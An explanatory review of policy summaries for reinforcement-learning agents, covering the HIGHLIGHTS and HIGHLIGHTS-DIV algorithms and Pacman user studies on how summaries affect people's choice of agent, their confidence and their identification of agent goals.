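# Policy summaries of agent behavior: what users prefer and how accurately they identify agents

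## How policy summaries are made and how their value to users is measured

A policy summary is a small selection of clips, or a short text, that shows a person how an artificial agent behaves without making them watch everything it does. The agents here are programs that make long series of decisions, for example to play a video game or drive a simulated car. Nearly all of them learned by reinforcement learning, which means they tried actions and shifted toward those that earned rewards. What they learned is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it. Someone who has to choose between two such agents, or decide how far to leave one unattended, therefore needs another way to find out how they behave.

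Policy summaries are part of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from that field and counts only 13 that summarize a policy through sequences of states and actions. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) use a medical example to distinguish summaries from explanations of single decisions. An explanation gives the reasons an agent prescribed a drug to a particular patient, after the fact, while a summary shows which treatment the agent would choose for patients in several conditions, before anyone relies on the agent. They argue that a good summary covers the states a user is likely to care about, stays short, suits the user's purpose and indicates roughly how often the states it shows occur.

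To evaluate policy summaries, researchers ask people which summary they prefer or find more helpful, and test whether people who have seen a summary can answer questions about the agent correctly. The two kinds of results may not agree.

### States, policies and Q-values in Pacman

Much of this research uses some version of the arcade game Pacman. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses one in which Pacman moves through a maze full of pellets while ghosts chase him. He earns 10 points for eating a regular pellet and 50 for a power pellet, which also makes the ghosts edible for a while. Each ghost he eats earns 200 points.

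A state is the situation at one moment, including the positions of Pacman, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. In each state the agent has at most four actions (up, down, left, right), and its policy is the rule for choosing among them. The reward function is the scoring rule the agent is trained to maximize, which may differ from the game's own points. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) trained one Pacman agent that earned reward only for power pellets, so it had a different goal from an ordinary agent in the same maze. A trajectory is a series of consecutive states and the agent's action in each, which a viewer sees as a short clip.

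The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the standard definition, which written out is

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ], starting in state s with action a and following policy π afterwards.

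E is the expected value, R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ is the reward after that, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a ghost is just to Pacman's left. Moving left has a low Q-value because it ends the game and forfeits the remaining pellets, while moving right has a high Q-value because Pacman can still collect them. Agents learn to estimate Q-values during training, and a badly trained agent has inaccurate estimates.

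### The summary problem

Amir and Amir give two reasons why simply watching an agent is a poor way to get to know it. Much of what an agent does is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and people shown a long recording may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss important moments.

They therefore pose the task as a selection problem. From recordings of the agent at work, choose a set of trajectories T = ⟨t₁, …, t_k⟩, where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and actions:

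t = ⟨(s_i, a_i), …, (s_{i+l−1}, a_{i+l−1})⟩.

The number k limits how much time a viewer has to spend. The length l is needed because a single frame means little without the frames around it. In the experiments, k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 steps of play from an agent that had played 50 simulated games.

Amir and Amir introduced two baselines for evaluating methods of choosing clips. The "first" summary shows the first k trajectories the agent encounters, which is roughly what a user with limited time would see by watching from the start. The random summary draws k trajectories uniformly from the recording, so situations that are common in play also tend to appear in the summary. The random summary is the more demanding baseline because it gives a fair sample of the agent's ordinary behavior. However, a single draw can be lucky, so Huber and colleagues generated ten random summaries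 and distributed them among their participants.

### HIGHLIGHTS

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm of Amir and Amir, fills the summary with moments in which the choice of action matters most. It runs while the agent plays:

1. Simulate the game. At every step, add the current state and action to a running list that holds the latest l of them.
2. Compute the importance of the current state from the agent's Q-values.
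3. If the summary holds fewer than k clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets a place only when its importance exceeds that of the least important state already there, which then drops out.
4. Let the game run on for a few more steps, then save the running list as the clip. With the settings of the 2018 experiments, a clip shows 29 states before the important one, the important state itself and 10 states after it.
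5. Ignore new candidates until 50 steps have passed, so that clips do not overlap, and continue until the simulations are over.

The waiting period in step 5 can make the algorithm miss important states. If a fairly important state enters the summary and a much more important one follows 20 steps later, the algorithm skips the later state, and the saved clip ends before it. Running many simulations makes this less of a problem, since similar moments are likely to recur.

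Everything depends on the score in step 2. Amir and Amir define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

the gap between the best and the worst action available. Their illustration is driving. Which of two streets to take in a city hardly matters if both lead to the same arrival time, whereas missing a highway exit can cost a lot. Saulières traces the notion of state importance to work by Clouse in 1996, and Amir and Amir took their formula from research on agents that teach other agents, where it had served to pick good moments for the teacher's advice.

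The formula's inventors acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the formula relies on the agent's own estimates, so a poor agent may not rate as important the states that a person would want to see. Summaries of weak agents can therefore be worse than summaries of strong ones, regardless of how the agents behave in them. Second, the formula is sensitive to the number of available actions. When every state offers many actions, there is nearly always a terrible one that the agent would never consider, so a large gap between the best and worst actions no longer identifies important states.

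### The second importance formula

Huber and colleagues ran into the problem of too many actions when they moved from the simple Pacman to the version for the Atari 2600 console. There the agent chooses among nine joystick positions, including diagonals and doing nothing. Many of these overlap: in a corridor where Pacman can only go left, "left" and "up-left" may have the same effect. An agent can therefore learn to play while almost never trying some of the positions. When Huber and colleagues counted how often their three agents chose each action, two of them showed a clear bias against certain ones. The Q-value of an action that the agent has hardly tried is largely uninformed by experience and can be arbitrarily low, which makes the minimum in the original formula close to meaningless. They replaced it with

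I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − second-highest_a Q(s, a),

the gap between the best action and the runner-up.

Replacing the best-minus-worst formula with best-minus-second-best can change which moments a viewer sees. The original formula measures how much expected return the agent would lose by taking the worst action instead of the best, and the new one measures how much it would lose by taking the second-best. For example, a summary might have room for only one of two states, A with Q-values (10, 9, 1, 0) for its four actions and B with (8, 3, 3, 2). A has two good actions and two terrible ones, while B has one action that is far better than the rest. The original formula selects A, because 10 − 0 = 10 is larger than 8 − 2 = 6. The new formula selects B, because 8 − 3 = 5 is larger than 10 − 9 = 1.

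The replacement formula, best-minus-second-best, avoids unreliable low Q-values but misses some important states, again because actions overlap. If "left" and "up-left" both carry Pacman away from a ghost and every other action is fatal, the best and second-best Q-values are nearly equal, so the state scores close to zero despite the danger. Researchers have since used both formulas. Septon and colleagues used best-minus-worst for a driving simulation with five actions and best-minus-second-best for Atari Pacman, so the name HIGHLIGHTS can refer to different selections of clips in different studies.

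### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

Important moments often resemble one another. If a Pacman agent's most important moments are narrow escapes from ghosts, HIGHLIGHTS may show five narrow escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same 2018 paper, tries to avoid this repetition. It compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, according to some measure of distance between states, rather than with the least important one. If the new state is more important than its closest match, it replaces that match; otherwise the summary stays as it was.

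Suppose the summary has room for two states, importance follows the best-minus-worst formula, and the game contains a near-copy of A with importance 9. HIGHLIGHTS keeps A (importance 10) and its copy (9) and drops B (6). If A and B are already in the summary, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the copy with A and rejects it because it is less important. B stays in the summary even though it is less important than the copy, so the viewer sees two kinds of situation.

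The order of events can affect the summary. If HIGHLIGHTS-DIV fills empty places as HIGHLIGHTS does, and A and its copy both appear before B, they take both places. B is then left out because it is not more important than whichever of them it resembles more.

Huber and colleagues' procedure avoids this. They recorded 10,000 steps of play for each agent, then ranked all the states and worked down the list, skipping any state too similar to those already in the summary or in the surrounding clips. In the example above, this selects A and B regardless of the order of play. To set the threshold for similarity, they measured the distances between 1,000 randomly drawn states and found by inspection that a cut-off at 3% of that distribution left no obvious duplicates. Because they measured distance by directly comparing pixels, two nearly identical escapes in opposite corners of the maze can still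 count as different.

Both algorithms show an agent at its critical moments, which by design are not its typical ones. The clips don't show whether such a moment occurs once a minute or once in fifty games, and Amir and Amir list this among the things that future summaries should convey. Summaries can also be based on something other than importance. Some researchers choose the states from which a learner could best reconstruct the policy, and *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to describe the agent's behavior in writing.

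### What users are asked

User studies of summaries draw on six measures. The upper three in the table record opinions, and the lower three have right answers.

| Measure | What the user does | Result for a user who has understood nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference rating | Says which of two summaries is better or more helpful | No right answer; the midpoint of the scale means no preference |
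| Explanation satisfaction | Agrees or disagrees with statements about the summary | No right answer |
| Confidence rating | Says how sure they are of an answer in a test | No right answer |
| Agent selection | Chooses the better-performing of two agents | 50% correct |
| Agent identification | Matches a summary to an agent, a goal or a trait | 25% correct with four options |
| Action prediction | Says what the agent will do in a state not shown before | 25% correct with four actions, 11% with nine |

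Amir and Amir collected preference ratings by showing participants two summaries side by side, one from each method, and telling them that both showed the same agent. Participants then marked on a scale from 1 to 7 which video was more helpful for assessing the agent's capabilities. Each rating is a participant's guess about their own understanding, made before they have found out whether it is right.

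Most satisfaction questions derive from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. In its questionnaire, users rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover whether the user understands how the system works; whether the explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete; whether it tells them how to use the system and serves their goals; and whether it shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues later published their set of measures in a journal as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

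The evidence that the questionnaire works is modest. Thirty-five people at a meeting of researchers in explainable AI judged which statements belonged in it, and their answers were consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, where 1 would mean all items rise and fall together). Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the bad ones were sparse, padded with irrelevant details and partly false. Even if the questionnaire can distinguish such bad explanations from expert ones, it may not distinguish between two reasonable video summaries.

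Researchers who study summaries shorten and reword the statements. Participants in the study by Huber and colleagues rated whether the videos gave them an idea of the agents' strategies, contained sufficient detail, contained irrelevant details and were useful for the task. The statement about irrelevant details is an odd one to include because Hoffman and colleagues had dropped it after many of their respondents found it confusing. Agreement with it is also a negative rating, unlike agreement with the others, so researchers have to reverse the answers before averaging.

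Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish satisfaction from the user's mental model, which is what the person actually understands about the system. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model, which in turn leads to better performance and a suitable degree of trust. Every study that collects both satisfaction scores and test results checks part of this hypothesis.

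After answering a test question, users rate their confidence in the answer. The rating is informative only alongside that answer, because high confidence in a wrong answer is a hazard. Amir and Amir suggest one reason summaries might make users confident but wrong: viewers may think a short video showed them enough because they don't know what it left out.

### Tests with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that research on explainable reinforcement learning relies too heavily on users' opinions. They write that answers to subjective questions may change with the wording and the respondent, and that researchers often use such answers to call an explanation successful without testing whether it helps people do a task. They would still collect opinions, partly to find out whether people's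 beliefs about an explanation match its effects. User studies of any kind are scarce. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which only 16 of 74 explainable reinforcement learning papers included one.

To test agent selection, Amir and Amir showed participants summaries of two different agents, both made by the same method, and asked which agent they would like to play on their behalf. Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for choosing the agent with the higher average game score. The clips left out the score so that it would not reveal the answer. Because the correct choice depends on ordinary game points, an agent trained with a different reward function, such as one that rewards only eating power pellets, may do exactly what it was trained to do and still be the wrong choice.

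Agent identification covers a looser group of tests, and accuracy needs to be compared with a chance level that depends on the test's format. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Their 100 participants saw an explanation of an agent's behavior and picked its goal from the four, so guessing should succeed 25% of the time. The study tested four types of explanation, none of which was a HIGHLIGHTS summary. Average accuracy ranged from 22.5% to 53.0%, and one type's average of 28.7% was only 3.7 percentage points above the rate expected from guessing.

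The 25% baseline for guessing can be misleading because people do not guess evenly. When the explanation described the agent's next action in words, participants answered "survive" 144 times out of 400 (36%). Someone who guessed "survive" blindly at the same rate would be right on 36% of the questions where surviving was the true goal. Participants were right on 46.5% of those questions, which is 21.5 percentage points above 25% but only 10.5 above 36%.

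Other identification tests have no simple chance level. Huber and colleagues asked participants to describe an agent's strategy in their own words and to pick, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to the agent. They needed a scoring scheme to turn those answers into numbers, and a group's score means little unless compared with another group's.

Action prediction is the easiest of these tests to set up, since the researcher only has to run the policy on new states and record its actions. Gyevnar and Towers argue that the answer may be easy to guess. In a Pacman corridor, two of the four moves lead into a wall, so anyone who knows the game can score above 25% without having seen the agent. They add that knowing the next move reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds or thousands of steps to reach a goal. Asking users to identify the goal avoids that problem but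 requires several reward functions and a separately trained agent for each. For all such tests, they recommend adding a group that receives no explanation, to measure how well people do with guessing and common sense alone. A random summary is not a full substitute for that group, because it also shows the agent's behavior.

### Study designs and the odds ratio

In a within-subject design, every participant tries every method. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used this design in its summarization study, where each of 20 people completed one trial with the new method and one with a baseline. Huber and colleagues instead used a between-subject design, in which each participant sees only one method, and divided 134 recruits among four versions of their videos. A between-subject design requires more people, but it prevents experience with one method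 from affecting the response to another.

Several studies report how much a method helps as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with one method (correct answers divided by wrong ones) divided by the odds with the other. Amir and Amir treat values from 1.5 to 3 as small effects, from 3 to 5 as medium and above 5 as large. An odds ratio is hard to judge without the accuracy percentages, because a ratio of 4 can mean that accuracy rose from 50% to 80% or from 90% to about 97%.

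## The 2018 Pacman experiments on choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS in the same 2018 paper that introduced it, running two experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Experiment 1, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with "first" clips and random clips. Experiment 2, with 48 participants, dropped the "first" clips and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids repetition.

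### Three agents and two tasks

The agents differed only in how long they had trained. The weak agent trained for 200 episodes (complete games) and scored 2,262 points on average. The medium agent trained for 400 episodes and scored 2,732, and the strong agent trained for 2,000 and scored 3,826. The weak and medium agents are hard to tell apart, because the gap of 470 points equals little more than eating two extra ghosts per game. The weak and strong agents ought to be easy to tell apart, because the gap is 1,564 points, or nearly eight ghosts. The medium and strong pair is between these two in difficulty.

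Participants read a tutorial on the rules of Pacman and had to pass a quiz. They then made nine choices, one for each of the three pairs of agents with each of the three summary methods. For each choice, they watched five clips of each agent with the score hidden, chose an agent, explained why, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They received $1.50 plus a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The order of the pairs and the side of the screen on which each agent appeared were random.

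In the preference task that followed, each person made four comparisons between summaries of the same agent, covering two of the three agents. Amir and Amir then aligned the ratings of Experiment 1 so that 7 always meant a preference for HIGHLIGHTS, 1 a preference for the other method, and 4 no preference.

### Which clips helped people choose correctly

In Experiment 1, participants chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with "first" clips (odds ratio 12.09) or random clips (odds ratio 2.38). If participants had chosen correctly half the time with each type of baseline clip, these ratios would mean they chose correctly about 92% and 70% of the time, respectively, with HIGHLIGHTS.

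The odds ratio is also safer to rely on than the p-value in the comparison with random clips. Amir and Amir report p = 0.001 for a chi-square of 6.93, but with one degree of freedom the p-value should be about 0.008. The difference is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

HIGHLIGHTS beat the "first" clips on all three pairs of agents, but it beat random clips significantly only on the medium–strong pair. Amir and Amir suggest that the weak and medium agents play so similarly that the choice is hard with any summary, while the weak and strong agents play so differently that random clips are enough. This is plausible, but Experiment 2 gives some reason to doubt it, because participants there did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on all the pairs (overall odds ratio 3.06). Each pair in Experiment 1 yielded only 40 choices per method, and different participants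 could see different random summaries, so some of the variation between pairs may be due to chance. When Amir and Amir pooled the two experiments, the advantage over random clips was significant for every pair.

In their written explanations, participants typically named something the agent could do, such as eating ghosts, after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips of the two easier pairs, and tended to describe the agent's general behavior after watching random clips of the two harder pairs. Others noted that one agent had "more of the screen cleared", which is a sensible clue but close to reading the hidden score.

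Experiment 2 mainly tested whether more varied clips help. On the weak–medium pair, participants were more likely to pick the better agent with the more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with plain HIGHLIGHTS, with an odds ratio of 4.2. That would raise a 50% success rate to about 81%. There was no significant difference on the other two pairs. Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had an odds ratio of 5.15 across all pairs.

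Participants did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on the weak–medium pair than those in Experiment 1, which makes HIGHLIGHTS-DIV look better by comparison. Amir and Amir argue that everyone used every method, so an inattentive group should have done badly with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV too. The difference between the two methods also remained significant when they added the HIGHLIGHTS data from Experiment 1.

This deals with careless participants, but viewers can still be misled by clips that happen to be unrepresentative. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries of this pair often mentioned that the weak agent got caught by ghosts, or that the medium agent ate some. These are single events in videos of five clips each. The medium agent presumably gets caught sometimes too, and a summary that showed this might have led viewers to choose the weak agent instead. Amir and Amir want summaries to convey how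 common each situation is because viewers may give single events too much or too little weight.

The evidence that important moments work better than random ones is stronger than the evidence that variety helps, because HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips in both experiments, while the gain from variety comes from one pair of agents in one experiment. Both results also rest on three agents playing one game, and the statistical tests account for variation among participants but not among agents.

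### How the opening clips made the best agent look reckless

The "first" clips misled participants most when they compared the weak and strong agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir call these summaries "particularly misleading". Participants often described the strong agent as risky, and one predicted that its risky turns would end its game before the weak agent's. The researchers hypothesize that the strong agent took more risks early in the game.

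The participants may have judged the agent's risks correctly but missed what it gained by taking them. The strong agent could escape ghosts and use power pellets to turn on them. Its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this, but its "first" summary did not. In the preference task, one participant praised a HIGHLIGHTS summary for showing how good the agent was at "leading the ghosts". An agent that draws ghosts close before eating a power pellet can eat them for points. A viewer who sees it draw the ghosts close but never sees it eat them has good reason to think it careless. Amir and Amir did not test this explanation, but it fits their hypothesis and what participants wrote.

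The same thing could happen to anyone who watches an agent from the start. The odds ratio of 12.09 reflects both how good the HIGHLIGHTS clips were and how bad the opening clips were, at least for these agents. The comparison with random clips better measures the benefit of selecting moments by importance.

### Which summaries people preferred

Participants in Experiment 1 preferred HIGHLIGHTS, with a median rating of 6 against "first" clips and 5 against random clips. But when Amir and Amir analyzed each agent separately, the preference was significant only for the strong agent, where the medians were 7 and 6. Each participant rated summaries of only two agents, so each agent had fewer ratings than there were participants, and a mild preference would have been easy to miss.

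Amir and Amir offer two explanations for the stronger preference. One is that a skilled agent has more to show, so the choice of moments to include in a summary matters more. The other is that the weaker agents' inaccurate Q-values may have led HIGHLIGHTS to choose worse clips. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because longer training improves both an agent's play and its Q-values. Researchers could separate them by using a strong agent's Q-values to select a weak agent's clips, then checking whether people still found the summary no more helpful than random clips.

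In Experiment 2, the median rating against random clips was again 5, and the preference was again significant only for the strong agent, this time barely (p = 0.05). The comparison between HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS is more surprising, because people hardly preferred HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's varied clips even though those clips had made them much better at choosing the better player in the weak–medium pair. For the medium agent, the median was 3, on the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV side of the midpoint, but the preference was marginal at most (p = 0.1). For the strong agent, the median was 4, the midpoint.

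This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Amir and Amir report no preference ratings between the two methods for the weak agent, so only the medium agent's ratings are relevant to the pair where accuracy rose, and those lean the same way as the accuracy result. The tasks also differed. A clip of the weak agent being caught may be most useful next to a video of the medium agent eating ghosts, but participants in the preference task never saw the two agents together.

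Amir and Amir did not ask participants to compare HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with random clips. They inferred that people would prefer HIGHLIGHTS-DIV because participants preferred it to HIGHLIGHTS and preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips. This inference is weak because the preference for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS is the marginal result described above.

### Confidence that did not follow accuracy

Participants' confidence matched their accuracy less well than their preferences did. For each pair of agents, the table shows whether the method named first led to higher accuracy or confidence than the method it was compared with. "No difference" means no statistically significant difference, and the numbers are odds ratios.

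| Methods compared | Measure | Weak–medium | Medium–strong | Weak–strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIGHLIGHTS and "first", Experiment 1 | Accuracy | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| | Confidence | No difference | Higher (7.44) | Higher (3.64) |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random, Experiment 1 | Accuracy | No difference | Higher | No difference |
| | Confidence | Differs, direction unclear | No difference | Differs, direction unclear |
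| HIGHLIGHTS and random, Experiment 2 | Accuracy | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| | Confidence | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and HIGHLIGHTS, Experiment 2 | Accuracy | Higher (4.2) | No difference | No difference |
| | Confidence | Higher (3.68) | No difference | Higher (2.82) |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random, Experiment 2 | Accuracy | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| | Confidence | No difference | No difference | Higher (3.72) |

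The two unclear entries come from an error in the paper. Amir and Amir write that participants facing the low-difficulty (weak–strong) pair were more confident with random clips (odds ratio 2.2), but in the next sentence they write that participants facing the same pair were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS (odds ratio 2.3). One of these results presumably belongs to the weak–medium pair, since they discuss the medium–strong pair separately, but the wording doesn't make clear which.

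In both experiments, differences in confidence did not match differences in accuracy. In Experiment 1, HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved accuracy over random clips only on the medium–strong pair, where confidence did not rise. On the other two pairs, accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods, but confidence did, in opposite directions. In Experiment 2, people chose the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their choices.

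Accuracy and confidence gave the same result in only 5 of the table's 15 cases. This count is crude because a real difference can fail to reach significance in a sample of 40 or 48 people. For the comparisons with random clips in Experiment 2, Amir and Amir also tested accuracy on all three pairs together, which makes a difference easier to detect. Still, a researcher who had asked only about confidence in Experiment 2 would have wrongly concluded that HIGHLIGHTS was no better than random clips.

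*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later study of other summary techniques, similarly found that participants' confidence depended little on which technique had produced the clips they watched. The overall test gave p = 0.047, which the paper counts as not significant, although one pair of techniques differed clearly.

### Do viewers know what a summary leaves out?

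Amir and Amir hypothesize that the mismatch arises because viewers don't know what a short summary left out. A viewer who sees five random clips without ghost-eating can't tell whether the agent is unable to eat ghosts or the clips just didn't show it.

The experiments did not test this hypothesis, since nobody asked participants what they thought was missing. Some support comes from a psychology study, *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), in which 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The other participants read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side. Those who read only one side rated their information just as adequate as the full group did, and felt just as competent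 to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendations, averaging 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the full group. When some of them later read the missing arguments, their confidence fell.

The people with less information in this experiment had read only arguments that agreed with each other, which could raise confidence regardless of how much was missing. Policy summaries can be more mixed, because five clips of Pacman need not all support the same conclusion about the agent. The "first" clips of the strong agent are most like the one-sided article, because they apparently showed the risks it took but not the rewards.

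Consumer researchers call a similar effect omission neglect. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, describe it as insensitivity to missing or unknown features, which leads people to judge a product strongly and confidently on little evidence. They also review research showing that people notice omissions better when they are experts on the type of product, because they know what they should have been told, or when someone points out that something is missing. If the same holds for policy summaries, a short list of the situations that the clips don't cover might make viewers' confidence more realistic, and this would be easy to test.

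The 2018 results suggest that viewers notice some omissions. All the summaries were equally short and left out nearly everything the agent did, yet people were less confident with "first" clips than with HIGHLIGHTS on two of the three pairs. Perhaps they noticed that the opening of a game shows little of what a player can do. The hypothesis that viewers overlook omissions fits the finding that confidence was the same with HIGHLIGHTS and random clips in Experiment 2, but it doesn't fully explain the lower confidence with "first" clips.

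Amir and Amir took the mismatch as a reason to let people explore an agent's behavior for themselves. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system for doing this. The user describes a situation through drop-down menus, for example a simulated car that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recordings. In a study where people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent, those who could ask for clips did better than those who had a fixed summary. Users can check a suspected gap this way, but they still have to think of the right situation to ask about.

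### Choosing the stronger player and understanding its goals

Agent selection directly measures whether a summary helps people find the higher-scoring agent. It can't show whether people understood what an agent was trying to do, because the three agents had the same goals and differed in training time. A participant could choose correctly by noticing that one agent had cleared more of the maze or had eaten a ghost. One participant justified a choice by writing that Pacman "went the way I would have", which describes the participant's own strategy as much as the agent's.

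Two agents can also be equally skilled but have different goals. For example, both might average 3,000 points, one by hunting ghosts and the other by collecting pellets and keeping its distance. Agent selection has no right answer for this pair, yet a user might care a great deal about the difference. A user could also understand that two agents have the same goal and still fail to see which one pursues it better.

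A year later, Amir and colleagues distinguished predicting which agent will perform better from understanding an agent's reward function. Their list of ways to evaluate summaries includes both, and they cite the 2018 experiments for the first. They propose testing the second by asking users directly about the agent's goals or how it values different situations. Huber and colleagues later used both kinds of task in one study, with Pacman agents trained on different rewards.

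An agent's goal can be hard to recognize from video. In the goal test by Towers and colleagues, the most successful explanation was a clip of the agent in a similar situation during its training. When the agent's real goal was to eat dots, participants who watched these clips picked that goal 41% of the time and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 46% of the time. A Pacman agent that clears the maze of dots will run over energy pills on the way, so the two goals can look alike in a short clip. In the 2018 experiments, a participant who misread an agent's goal like this could still have earned the bonus on every choice.

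## Telling apart Pacman agents trained on different rewards

Huber and colleagues tested whether people can recognize what an agent was trained to pursue. Unlike the agents in the 2018 study, theirs had all trained for the same length of time but on different rewards. They posted the study as a preprint in 2020 and published the final version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Participants, again recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, described the strategies of three Pacman agents and chose the better player from each pair. After each test, they rated their satisfaction with the videos.

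Huber and colleagues report 134 participants in the preprint and 133 in the journal article. But the journal article also reports 402 answers to questions that each participant answered three times, which implies 134 participants.

### Three reward functions

All three agents learned to play the Atari version of Pacman with the same algorithm, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the pixels on the screen, and trained for 5 million steps. In this version, the ghosts Pacman eats after a power pellet (Huber and colleagues call it a power pill) are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in succession. The agents differed in what earned them reward:

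- The regular agent earned reward in proportion to the game's own points.
- The power-pill agent earned reward only for eating power pills.
- The fear-ghosts agent earned the same rewards as the regular agent but lost 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

The power-pill agent has the most distinctive goal, since it gains nothing by chasing the ghosts it has turned blue and edible. The regular and fear-ghosts agents should be harder to tell apart because they earn reward for the same things. As Huber and colleagues point out, the regular agent also learns to fear ghosts to some extent, since it loses future rewards when it is eaten.

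### Four versions of the videos

Each participant saw videos made of either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps, which gave four groups of 33 or 34 people. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were selected using the best-minus-second-best importance formula. A summary had five clips, each showing a chosen state with the ten states before it and the ten after it. At four frames per state and 30 frames per second, that is about 14 seconds of play per agent.

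A saliency map is an overlay, here in green, that marks the pixels that contributed most to an agent's decision. Huber and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the action the agent chose and works backward through the network, dividing that value among the neurons that contributed to it until every pixel has a share. Under the usual rule, if a neuron holds 6 and its inputs contributed 3, 2 and 1, they receive 3, 2 and 1. In most of the layers that process the image, Huber and colleagues instead gave the whole 6 to the largest contributor. The resulting map has fewer highlighted areas, which in Pacman lie mostly around Pacman himself.

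To check that the maps depended on what the network had learned, the researchers replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting with the output. The maps changed, but they depended too little on the last layers, which turn the processed image into Q-values, so they hardly distinguish between actions. A viewer can see roughly which part of the screen the agent relied on, but not why it went left instead of right.

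### Scoring what people wrote and selected

In the strategy test, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three of six objects as most important to it. Two of the researchers who had trained the agents decided before the study how many points each object would earn. Huber and colleagues print the full answer key in the preprint:

| Object selected | Power-pill agent | Regular agent | Fear-ghosts agent |
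| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacman | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Normal pellets | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Power pills | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Normal ghosts | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Blue ghosts | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cherries | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best possible total | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Objects connected to an agent's specific goal add one point. Pacman adds one point for every agent because the researchers considered his position the agents' main source of information. An object subtracts one point if it is unrelated to the reward, and half a point if it affects the reward but the agent did not focus on it.

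For the power-pill agent, selecting power pills and Pacman earns the full 2 points. Adding blue ghosts reduces the score to 1, though this mistake is understandable because the agent keeps turning ghosts blue. Selecting normal pellets, normal ghosts and cherries gives −3. Anyone who selects more than three objects gets zero.

The researchers scored the participants' written descriptions separately. An outside coder identified 67 concepts in them, which the researchers combined into 16 groups. For each agent, a group was worth +1 if it matched the researchers' account of the strategy, 0 if it described a side effect, and −1 otherwise. For example, writing that the power-pill agent heads for power pills and ignores the ghosts would score 2 points. Writing that it eats power pills in order to hunt ghosts would score 0, because the −1 for hunting cancels the +1 for power pills.

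The test of choosing the better agent was much like the one in 2018. The right answer was again the agent with the higher average game score, this time calculated over the recorded steps that the clips came from. Huber and colleagues do not report those averages, so it is hard to judge how difficult it was to choose between the agents in each pair.

### Selected clips raised accuracy on both tests

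The journal article gives some results of the choice test as the number of correct choices out of three and others as proportions. The table converts them all to the number correct out of three.

| Average per participant | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Random clips with saliency maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy test: object score (maximum 7) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
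| Strategy test: satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.12 | 3.52 |
| Choice test: correct choices (out of 3) | 1.63 | 2.1 | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| Choice test: satisfaction | No significant difference between groups | | | |

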